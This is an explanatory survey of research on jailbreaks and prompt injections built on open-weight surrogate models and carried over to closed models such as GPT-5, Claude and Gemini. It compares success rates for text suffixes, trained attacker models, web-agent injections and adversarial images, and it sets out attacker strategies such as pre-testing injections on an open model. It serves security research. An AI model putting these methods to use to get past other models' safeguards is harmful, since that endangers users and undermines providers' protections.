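The attack succeeded on 18.67% of requests to GPT-5. Six other attack methods succeeded on none, including two that revise their messages based on the target's answers. The attack's advantage was much smaller on GPT-4.1, where it succeeded on 46.67% of requests, compared with 43.33% for the best other method and 16.33% for plain requests.

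The GPT-5 result is not a pure test of transfer, because the researchers compared settings on GPT-5. The search lengthens its text in steps, and the success rates were 1.67%, 16.67%, 18.67% and 16.00% when it could add up to one, two, four or eight tokens per step, respectively. An attacker working only on Vicuna wouldn't have known to avoid the one-token limit, but the other three settings had similar success rates.

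Lian and colleagues accessed GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, and in many cases the model began a harmful answer before Azure's filter cut it off. The 18.67% success rate therefore understates how often the attack got past GPT-5's own training, though it is the better figure for an attacker who has to go through Azure.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues reported 70%, so the zeros don't prove that GPT-5 resists all other attacks. The two studies differ in the attack, the judge, the filtering and the selection of attacks, so the gap between 70% and 18.67% can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

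### Replaying only the prompts that worked

In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) attacked systems in which a model drafts several answers and a scoring program helps choose one. Their method, RefDiv, searches for prompts that make the drafts compliant and similar, which leaves few safe ones to choose from. They ran it on four open models with the 520 requests in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

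The successful prompts were then sent to GPT-4.1, o3-mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the easiest to attack, and o3-mini was generally the hardest. The highest success rate against o3-mini was 34%, for prompts found on Llama 3.1 8B when the set-up drafted eight answers and picked one.

That 34% excludes every request for which the search failed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search succeeded on 46.5% of requests in this set-up. If each success supplied one prompt, the researchers showed that the attack works on o3-mini for about 16% of all requests (0.34 × 0.465). The transfer results also don't include a success rate for plain requests on the closed models.

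### Carrying over the attacker instead of the attack

An attacker can also train a model to write attacks by having it try them on an open model. The trained model can then write new attacks for requests it has not seen. Its skill at writing attacks may transfer to closed models with less dependence on the open model than any single text has.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, trained such a model with Llama 3.1 8B as the only practice target. The training rewarded successful attacks and variety among them. The trained model writes all its messages in advance, without seeing the target's replies. The researchers generated ten conversations for each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

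On Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded on 27.9% of AdvBench requests within one try and 71.0% within ten. If every request had a 27.9% chance on each try, ten tries would have succeeded on 96%, so some requests must be much harder than others. On HarmBench, the rates were 13.2% for one try and 52.8% for ten. The one-try rate is close to the 17.5% that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found on Claude Opus 4.7, so much of the apparent conflict between 71% and 17.5% comes from the number of tries and the set of requests.

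Besides computing, training cost about $24 in fees for OpenAI's models, which judged the practice attacks. The low cost adds to the risk, but using OpenAI's models meant that the preparation was not entirely private. An attacker who wanted secrecy would have to use open models as judges too.

Song and colleagues did not report results for plain requests alongside these, but some of the other attacks they tested serve as a rough check. Two of them succeeded on only about 2% of AdvBench requests to Claude Opus 4.6 in ten tries, so Claude evidently did not answer most of the requests under just any wording.

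*MJ* (2026) reports the highest transfer rate, using an attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model. Without further training, the attacker's average success rate on GPT-4.1 mini was 98.45% across three sets of requests and three independent judges. Because the judges agreed, this result is more reliable than one based on the surrogate's own scores. However, GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about better-defended models.

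*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returned to optimising individual attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B as the surrogate. Transfer success averaged 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An external judge scored the replies. The paper gives no baseline for the closed models, and its starting prompts were already jailbreak attempts. Before any optimisation, these prompts worked 16% to 40% of the time on a range of small open models, so they may account for a good part of the success on closed ones.

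Wu and colleagues ran two versions of their search. One looked for the strongest attacks on the surrogate, and the other favoured attacks at points where a small change would have a large effect. Attacks from the first version did worse on every closed model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the second. Overfitting, which limited the suffixes of 2023, may explain this result too.

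| Test | Surrogate | Closed target | Success rate | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 70% of 40 selected attacks | Not tested |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% of 40 selected attacks | Not tested |
| Lian and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | GPT-5 | 18.67% | 0% |
| Lian and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4.1 | 46.67% | 16.33% |
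| Nahin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | o3-mini | 34% of successful prompts | None given with result |
| Song and colleagues, AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% in one try, 71.0% in ten | None given with result |
| Song and colleagues, AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 mini | 3.8% in one try, 20.0% in ten | None given with result |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% | None given with result |
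| *MJ* | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4.1 mini | 98.45% | None given with result |

### Is Claude harder to attack?

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's safety training is markedly better at resisting transferred attacks than OpenAI's or Google's. They noted that Claude Opus and the smaller Claude Sonnet did about equally well, which suggests that size isn't the reason. But they tested the models through public interfaces, where a separate filter could produce the same pattern. Wu and colleagues found the same order, with Claude the hardest to attack and Gemini the easiest. They listed filters, model size and training as possible causes and said that they could not separate these with their experiments.

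*CoFiBreak* found the opposite ranking of Claude and GPT. With ten tries per request, its attack succeeded on 71.0% of AdvBench requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.0% of those to GPT-5 mini. Eight of the ten attack methods that Song and colleagues compared did better on Claude than on GPT-5 mini, so the difference wasn't specific to the new method. They also found that different kinds of framing worked on different models. A provider can therefore look strong against one family of attacks and weak against another, so a study that tests only one method can't rank providers in general.

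Google's models were the most consistently vulnerable to transferred attacks. Gemini was the easiest of the three companies' models to attack in the tests by Wu, Song, Nahin and their colleagues. In the test by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, it tied with GPT-5, and only the older GPT-4o mini was more vulnerable. Some of these tests used a smaller Flash model, though, so they don't always compare each company's best model.

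### Do attacks transfer better from strong models to weak ones?

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed attacks among four open models before turning to closed ones. The table shows how many of the attacks found on each row's model scored four or five on each column's model.

| Found on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
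| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

gpt-oss-120b was the most robust of the four models, and attacks found on the others rarely worked on it. Attacks found on Qwen3-8B succeeded on gpt-oss-120b only 2% of the time, while attacks found on gpt-oss-120b succeeded on Qwen3-8B 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that attacks found on strong models tend to work on weaker ones but the reverse is rare, so large open models make better surrogates.

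The table supports the claim about targets much better than the claim about surrogates. Qwen3-8B was easy to attack whatever surrogate the attacks came from, and gpt-oss-120b was hard. Testing whether a robust surrogate produces better attacks requires comparing surrogates on the same target. On Qwen3-8B, attacks from gpt-oss-120b did worst, at 70%, against 82% and 92% for the other two surrogates. They also did worst on Llama 3.1 70B. They did best only on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released alongside gpt-oss-120b, and that may be due more to the models being related than to gpt-oss-120b's robustness.

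Nahin and colleagues offer stronger evidence that robust surrogates produce more transferable prompts. Prompts found on Llama 3.1 8B, the hardest of their four main open models to break, transferred best to closed models. The researchers suggested that a resistant model forces the search to find more sophisticated prompts. Another possible explanation is that the requests that worked on Llama were easier. When the search picked from eight drafts, it succeeded on 46.5% of requests on Llama and on more than 97% on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, so Llama's successes were a much more selective subset. But when the search explored answers as a branching tree, it succeeded on 96.7% of requests on Llama, which leaves little room for selection. Llama's prompts had the highest transfer rates overall across the two set-ups, so selection is probably not the whole explanation.

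### The same asymmetry in prompt injection

*It's a TRAP!* by Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tests prompt injection on web agents, which are models that operate a browser for a user. The researchers built copies of six popular websites and hid instructions in places such as calendar entries and posts. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link leading to the attacker's site, so no judge was needed to score the results.

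Six models were tested on the same 630 combinations of task and injection. The injections succeeded in 13% of the combinations on GPT-5, 27% on gpt-oss-120b and 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Only 38.0% of the injections that worked on gpt-oss-120b also worked on GPT-5, while 81.2% of those that worked on GPT-5 also worked on gpt-oss-120b.

Those two percentages describe the same overlap. 80 injections worked on GPT-5, about 171 worked on gpt-oss-120b, and about 65 worked on both, which is 81% of 80 but 38% of 171. When two models face the same attacks, the percentage is always higher for the model that fewer attacks work on, because the overlap is divided by a smaller number. Nobody developed an injection on either model, so the asymmetry isn't evidence that working on a robust model yields better attacks.

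Someone who wants to attack GPT-5 would find it more useful to know how much they can learn from a trial on an open model. We can estimate this roughly from the published percentages.

| Open model used for the trial | If the injection worked there, chance on GPT-5 | If it failed there, chance on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% (71 of 273) | 3% (9 of 357) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% (65 of 171) | 3% (15 of 459) |
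| Llama 4 Maverick | 57% (59 of 104) | 4% (21 of 526) |

An injection sent without prior testing had a 13% chance of working on GPT-5. An attacker who first tested every injection on gpt-oss-120b, and sent only those that worked, would have tripled that rate. Testing on DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable model, would have doubled it. Llama 4 Maverick would have been the best filter of the three, because the fewest injections worked on it. However, it also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so its low rate may reflect limited ability more than resistance to injections.

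An attacker could get some of the benefit of a private trial without a surrogate, just by reading that buttons work. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5, and they worked far better than links on every model.

### What better open models would change

Attackers usually need attacks to transfer in the less favourable direction, from an open model to a better-defended closed one. If open models become as hard to break as closed ones, trials on them should become more informative about closed models, as the comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b suggests, but breaking them will also take more work. In the search by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, ten attempts per request succeeded on all requests to Qwen3-8B but only 40% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. Reaching 90% on gpt-oss-120b took 100 attempts per request.

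However, an open model that matches closed models at programming or science isn't necessarily as hard to jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B was easier to break than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, on average, across the five attack methods that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tried. If an open model is very easy to jailbreak, a successful attack on it is little evidence that the attack would work on closed models.

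Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Climbing the Hill* how much it can matter which model an attack is trained against. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. Training directly against either GPT model failed because no attempt succeeded, so Qwen had nothing to learn from. An earlier method that trained against the open model Llama 3.1 8B and the closed target together also scored zero.

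Practising first on GPT-4o mini, a weak closed model, raised the attacker's success rate against Luna within ten tries to only 1.4%. Practising on GPT-5 nano instead raised it to 87.5%. To make progress against Terra, the attacker then had to practise on Luna as well. Its success rate against Terra within ten tries was 45.0% with that extra step and 1.6% without it. Yin and colleagues concluded that each practice target must be hard enough to prepare the attacker for the next one, yet easy enough for some attempts to succeed.

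The successful runs by Yin and colleagues used only closed models as practice targets, so OpenAI could in principle have noticed the training. An attacker might be able to do some of this practice in private on an open model of suitable difficulty. The failure with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that an old, weak open model is not enough, but Yin and colleagues did not test more robust ones.

Some evidence also suggests that a strong surrogate isn't always necessary. Song and colleagues' attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 after training against Llama 3.1 8B, on which they succeeded 98.8% of the time. Lian and colleagues got some attacks past GPT-5 with the help of Vicuna-7B. Varying the attacks and trying repeatedly may partly make up for a weak surrogate, but this requires sending the closed model more messages. Withholding only the most robust open models would therefore not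 stop attackers from using open models to develop attacks on closed ones.

### The newest closed models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether attacks transfer from an open-weight surrogate to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The transfer rates above come from earlier models, and it is unclear whether the rates for these three would be higher or lower.

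The nearest evidence on transfer comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained an open model to carry out prompt injection attacks. Without further training, it succeeded within ten tries on 47.3% of test cases with GPT-6 Luna and 21.8% with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Before training, it scored zero on both. These results show that prompt injection skills can carry over to recent closed models from different companies, but the attacker learned those skills on closed GPT models.

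The only results for Anthropic's recent models are from direct attacks rather than transferred ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest family of automated jailbreaks succeeded on 5.0% of harmful requests to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. A success counted only if at least four of five judges confirmed it. The higher rate for Fable 5.1 shows that a newer version isn't necessarily harder to attack.

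## Do attacks hidden in images transfer too?

Most leading closed models accept images as well as text, so an attacker can also hide an attack in an image. So far, images optimised as jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer, but images altered to make a model misdescribe them often transfer. Earlier research had suggested that image attacks on chatbots would transfer at least as well as text attacks, because an image altered to fool one image classifier often fools others, as researchers have known for over a decade.

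### How a model reads an image

A common design has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that describe its content. A connector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the same form the language model receives words in. The language model then processes the converted picture together with the user's text and writes the reply.

Developers often reuse existing encoders. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use the same version of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. BLIP-2 uses the related EVA-CLIP, while InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use the less closely related InternViT and MoonViT.

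An attacker can alter an image much more finely than text. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, each between 0 and 255, and a slight change to one is invisible. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that a 20-token suffix has at most about 10^100 possible versions, and a picture of this size about 10^2,000,000. Searching for an attack is also easier with images, because the attacker can adjust colour values in small steps along the gradient, whereas text changes by whole tokens.

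### Image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. Most came from the Prismatic family, which combines a few encoders and language models in many ways, so the researchers could vary one part at a time. They optimised each image to make harmful answers more likely across a set of harmful requests. They then used Claude 3 Opus to judge whether the replies were both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

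They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was built on, within about 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

Optimising an image against several models at once didn't make it transfer either. The researchers built three images, each on a different group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, which suggests that eight models barely constrain the search. An image has so many adjustable colour values that the search can apparently exploit each model's peculiarities separately, without finding a weakness they share.

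Transfer appeared only between near-identical models. Four models started from the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and differed only in the amount of extra training data. An image built on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built on. An image also transferred partially to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training. After the model had trained three times as long, the image raised the score from 30% to about 40%.

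A small difference in training blocked transfer completely. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, and others train both together from the start. Images built on a model trained together from the start did not transfer to an otherwise identical model whose connector was first trained alone. Even an image built on eight close relatives of that model failed on it, although the same approach worked almost perfectly on the others. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way the connector passes images to the language model is critical.

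An attacker rarely has a near-identical copy of a closed model, let alone eight. The most likely exception is a closed product that a company made by lightly fine-tuning an open model, since anyone can download the original.

The study does not rule out transferable image jailbreaks, as Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. They tested no closed models and did not try more sophisticated ways of optimising the image. They questioned an earlier report of success by Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), who counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak and did not report how often models gave such replies without an attack. When Schaeffer's team sent one of that paper's example requests to the same target model with no image, it gave almost the same harmful answer.

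### Two networks that compute the same thing

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for why text and image attacks transfer differently. They argued that an attack on the input, which models share, can transfer because models trained on similar data respond to inputs in similar ways. An attack on a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from the input, usually can't transfer because each model may arrange those numbers differently.

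They proved this for a very simple case. Suppose network A turns an input x into H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Network B uses the same internal numbers after a transformation, such as a rotation, described by an invertible matrix Q. Its internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x), and its weights are Qᵀw. The transformation cancels out, so B gives the same output as A for every input:

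(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

If an attacker changes the input, both networks' outputs change by exactly the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal numbers, A's output changes by w · δ and B's by w · (Qδ), which are equal only if Q happens to preserve the part of δ that affects the output.

With two internal numbers, let w = (1, 0) and let Q be a quarter turn. Adding δ = (1, 0) raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged. If Q is instead a half turn, adding the same δ lowers B's output by 1, so the attack backfires.

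To find how much of an attack typically survives, Gupta and colleagues took Q to be a random rotation or reflection. The strongest attack of a given size on A points in the direction of w. The transfer ratio R is its effect on B divided by its effect on A:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw. Because Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H and a typical coordinate is about 1/√H in size. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average of R is zero, and half of all attacks push B the wrong way. Ignoring the sign, the average size for large H is

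E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

Many language models with seven or eight billion weights have H = 4,096. The formula gives √(2 / (3.1416 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012, so the attack keeps on average about 1.2% of its original strength, in either direction. This average only halves each time H quadruples, but the chance of strong transfer shrinks exponentially as H grows. For H = 4,096, the paper's bound puts the chance of keeping even 10% of the attack's strength at under three in a billion.

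Real networks trained on similar data are unlikely to differ by a random rotation, so 1.2% is not a prediction for actual models. A bigger gap is that an image is also an input. If two image-reading models computed the same function, the proof implies that an image attack would transfer perfectly between them. To explain the failed transfers, Gupta and colleagues must also claim that an image acts on the language model like an internal change. They argue that all the models receive text in much the same form, while each connector turns a picture into numbers in a form specific to its own language model. The proof can't establish this claim, so their explanation depends on their experiments.

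### Moving the attack in and out of the model

The researchers first trained ten small image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting points. Changes to the raw pictures fooled classifiers that weren't used to find those changes about as often as the ones that were, or slightly less often, so working with images does not in itself prevent transfer. Changes to the classifiers' internal numbers transferred far less, with partial exceptions at the first layer, where the classifiers had probably diverged least.

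For language models, Gupta and colleagues tested soft prompts, which are lists of numbers inserted where the model would normally receive words. They compared eight models in three groups. The models in each group had the same value of H, so a soft prompt made for one would fit the others. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another. This evidence is limited because success on the original model varied widely between runs, and an attack that works poorly on the original model is unlikely to work on others.

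Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of a small Llama 3 model, which the researchers made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at intervals. Many of the prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were built on. The versions' internal vectors for the same text pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

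A second measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs two models represent as similar. It separated the two groups less clearly, because the fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99 but some independent pairs also reached 0.99. This fits the proof, since a rotation doesn't change the score but does change what a given set of internal numbers does. A high score might still help predict whether text jailbreaks transfer, but it isn't enough to predict whether soft prompts do.

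The team then attacked 16 of the Prismatic image-reading models with text, building GCG suffixes on two models at a time and testing them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% across targets, even for a single suffix. It tended to be higher when the target shared a language model with the two used to build the suffix, but sharing a vision encoder made little difference. The test used no pictures, so it mainly confirms that text suffixes sometimes transfer between language models, with the same large variation that Meade and colleagues found.

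In the most direct test of the connector's role, Gupta and colleagues bypassed it by optimising its output instead of the picture that goes into the encoder. These attacks did transfer to other models. The researchers also found that no two models had similar internal numbers for the same pictures just after the connector, although models with the same language model became similar again by the final layer. Both findings support the view that image attacks stop transferring at the connector. Attackers can't use this method on a closed model, because its interface accepts pictures and not the connector's output.

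The connector probably doesn't fully explain the poor transfer. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) also found poor transfer between models that learn to handle images and text together, without a separately added encoder and connector. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the largest models are of this kind. They suspect that these models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not test this. They also cite research suggesting that models' internal representations become more similar as models grow. If that is right, image jailbreaks may transfer better between future models.

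### Newer image jailbreaks

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that searches with tighter constraints might find more transferable images, and a later result supports this for open models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* describes an image built using a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Together with a text instruction, the image raised the average success rate on AdvBench requests from 6% to 52% across five other open models. Part of the increase came from the instruction, which on four of those models succeeded about 26% of the time without the image and 58% with it.

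The gain was much smaller on closed models. On a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones, the average success rate across three small models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) was 32.26% with the attack and 20.00% without it. Two older image attacks did worse than no attack, at 11.48% and 14.59%.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, reported much higher success rates on newer closed models. Their images, built with Qwen3-VL-8B, succeeded on 41.94% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.05% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful request into a picture and needs no surrogate, succeeded on 17.25% and 19.71%.

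The open model can't be credited with the whole difference of about 25 percentage points, because the method also learns from how the target models have responded to other attack images. The attacker therefore has to query the target during development, so this isn't transfer in the strict sense. The choice of requests also matters. The attack succeeded most often in categories that included financial advice on both models and legal opinions on GPT-5.6. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* left both categories out of one of its tests because models may differ on whether such answers are harmful. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for plain requests to the closed models.

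### Making a closed model misdescribe a picture

In a separate line of research, the attacker slightly alters a picture of one thing, such as a dog, so that a model describes it as something else, such as a bus. The surrogates are usually open vision encoders with no language model attached. The attacker adjusts the dog picture until the encoders produce similar numbers for it and for a picture of a bus.

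The best-known method is M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper whose title reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Several teams have since built on it. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares M-Attack and three successors with the team's own method, PRAF-Attack, on 1,000 pairs of pictures. All five methods could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

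Each closed model wrote a one-sentence description of the altered picture and another of the intended picture. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were in meaning, from 0 to 1. The main test counted an attack as successful if the score was above 0.5, so two descriptions of the same subject could count as a match even if details were missing. A stricter threshold of 0.8 required the descriptions to agree closely.

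| Method | GPT-4o, threshold 0.5 | GPT-5.4, threshold 0.5 | GPT-4o, threshold 0.8 | GPT-5.4, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 23.0% | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| FOA | 71.2% | 27.6% | 24.8% | 3.4% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 83.9% | 36.9% | 39.5% | 5.5% |
| MPCAttack | 87.9% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 6.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 17.7% |

Chance matches between descriptions can't explain much of this, because the weakest method in the comparison succeeded on none of the closed models, even at the lower threshold. But the success rate depends heavily on the threshold. M-Attack-v2 seems to work on more than a third of the pictures shown to GPT-5.4 at the lower threshold and on about one in 18 at the higher one.

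Every method did far worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but newer models were not always harder to fool. At the lower threshold, PRAF-Attack succeeded on 69.2% of pictures with Claude 4.6 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7. GPT-5.4 was the most resistant of the six closed models tested at both thresholds. The six included two versions of Gemini. But in the text tests by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, Claude had resisted transferred jailbreaks much better than GPT-5 did. How well a model refuses harmful requests is apparently a poor guide to how easily an altered picture can mislead it.

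Improved methods reversed much of the drop in success rate on GPT-5.4. PRAF-Attack used a more varied set of surrogates than M-Attack-v2, but that probably explains only a small part of its advantage. When Wang and colleagues gave M-Attack-v2 the same surrogates, its success rate on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 72.3% to 76.8%, still well below PRAF-Attack's 86.0%. They did not repeat this check on closed models, but on a sample of 100 pictures, removing PRAF-Attack's step for selecting which encoder layers to match cut its success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. A low transfer rate can therefore be due to the current attack method as much as to the target's resistance.

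Cleaning an image before the model sees it makes attacks less likely to succeed. Across four open models, ordinary JPEG compression lowered PRAF-Attack's average success rate from 88.6% to 70.1%. A stronger defence, which uses an image-generating model to remove small alterations, lowered it to 42.7%.

### Misperception and jailbreaks

An attack that makes a model describe a dog as a bus doesn't have to overcome a refusal, because describing a picture isn't a harmful request. The 92.5% success rate on GPT-4o therefore can't be compared with a jailbreak rate, and it doesn't contradict the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported.

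The difference in goals may also explain why attacks that change what a picture appears to show transfer, while image jailbreaks mostly don't. Different encoders have to represent a picture's content in roughly the same way if the models using them are to describe it correctly, so a change that makes several encoders represent the picture as a bus has a fair chance of working on another. An image jailbreak has the harder task of keeping the language model from refusing many different requests. Gupta and colleagues list several differences between their attacks and the image attacks that do transfer, including whether the attack is meant to produce one particular output or to work for any harmful request, but they say it remains unclear which difference is decisive.

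Misperception can still do harm when a model acts on what it sees. The user is then the likely victim, as in prompt injection, and training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies altered images that get AI agents past price limits. Attacks built on one open surrogate succeeded on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time, and attacks built on two or more succeeded 41% to 45% of the time. Most of the gain came from adding the second surrogate. In the 2024 study, combining surrogates helped image jailbreaks transfer only when the surrogates were nearly identical to the target. The attacks on price limits didn't need such a close match, so they probably exploit something that the encoders share.

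An attacker could in principle combine the two aims by making a model read a harmless-looking picture as a page of written instructions. This seems difficult with present methods. Wang and colleagues report that PRAF-Attack performs poorly when the picture the attacker wants the model to see contains dense text, particularly if the original picture has strong patterns.

The surrogates for these attacks are mostly small encoders such as CLIP, which have been public for years and are part of many open models. Withholding the weights of a new large language model would do little to stop anyone from using these encoders.

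## Do shared training data and architecture explain transfer?

Language models resemble one another in several ways that could explain why an attack built on one sometimes works on another. Developers train them on much of the same web text, and nearly all of them use the same basic network design, the transformer. Developers also use similar methods to teach them to refuse harmful requests, and some train their models partly on the outputs of other models, which is called distillation.

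If transfer comes mainly from common web data, almost any capable open model would be a reasonable surrogate for a closed one, and no single release would make much difference. If it comes mainly from distillation or a shared developer, a few open models would be much better surrogates than the rest for a particular closed model.

Architecture is the weakest explanation for transfer. Almost all language models have similar architectures, so architecture can't explain why transfer rates vary from near zero to over 90%. Suffixes also failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, even though the models have the same developer and very similar training.

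The argument that shared training data explains transfer predates chatbots. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that image classifiers learn "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the picture can alter. Suppose photos of dogs tend to contain a faint texture that people don't notice. Any classifier trained on enough of these photos can predict labels better by using the texture, so adding it to a photo of a cat may make many classifiers label the cat a dog. Ball and colleagues list this theory alongside others from image research, including one by Demontis and colleagues (2019) that focuses on model complexity and the similarity of models' gradients.

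Zou and colleagues reasoned similarly about their suffixes, some of which transferred to Bard and Claude even though those models probably differed substantially from the surrogates in design and training. They took this as a sign that some transfer may be normal between any language models trained on similar sources.

The theory fits refusals less well than it fits image classification. An image classifier learns textures from its training photos, but a language model learns to refuse mostly from training that its developer adds after pretraining. Shared web data could lead two models to represent a request in similar ways without giving them the same gaps in their refusals.

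### Measuring how alike two models are

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models with more similar representations. They measured similarity by comparing which inputs produce similar activations in each model. Activations can't be compared one by one across models because their number and arrangement differ. Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, attacks on these internal values rarely transfer unless the models' representations are aligned.

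They gave both models the same harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, at a layer partway through the network. For every prompt, they then listed the other prompts with the closest activations. If N_A(i) is model A's list of neighbours for prompt i and N_B(i) is model B's, the similarity of the two models is

similarity = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / |N_A(i) ∪ N_B(i)|

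For a prompt about boiling an egg, model A's three nearest prompts might be about poaching an egg, cooking rice and making toast, and model B's about poaching an egg, cooking rice and cleaning a pan. The lists share two of their four distinct prompts, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

The real lists were longer, with 100 neighbours chosen from about 10,000 prompts, Angell (2026) said in a talk about the work. At that length, a score of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 neighbours, while two random lists would share about one and score 0.005. The team rarely saw scores above 0.5.

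The measure can compare models with different sizes and tokenizers, but it requires the activations of both models, so an attacker can't use it to find out which open model is most like GPT-5 or Claude.

### What predicted transfer among 20 open models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from three families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights. They applied 33 existing jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 inputs. They collected ten replies to each input from every model, and a language model judged the roughly two million replies. Each model could serve as the source of an attack on each of the other 19, giving 380 pairs.

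How strongly an attack worked on the source model and how similar the source and target were together predicted whether it would transfer. Similarity alone could not have predicted this, because it is the same in both directions, while attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other, as the replays between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B showed.

In the talk, Angell described the correlation between similarity and transfer as loose, but no highly similar pair had low transfer. The correlation was also tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights. If it keeps tightening with size, similarity may matter more for the largest closed models, but the study did not include any of them.

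The 380 pairs are weaker evidence than 380 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in 38 of them and one unusually vulnerable model can affect many results. Models from the same family were also more similar to each other, as expected, because they often share training data or are trained on one another's outputs. They may also share safety training, and a correlation can't separate these causes.

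The kind of jailbreak also affected transfer. Attacks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise a request by altering its text. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Some ciphers may have failed for a simpler reason. In one of the paper's examples, the model complied but gave a harmless answer, apparently because it had misinterpreted the disguised request.

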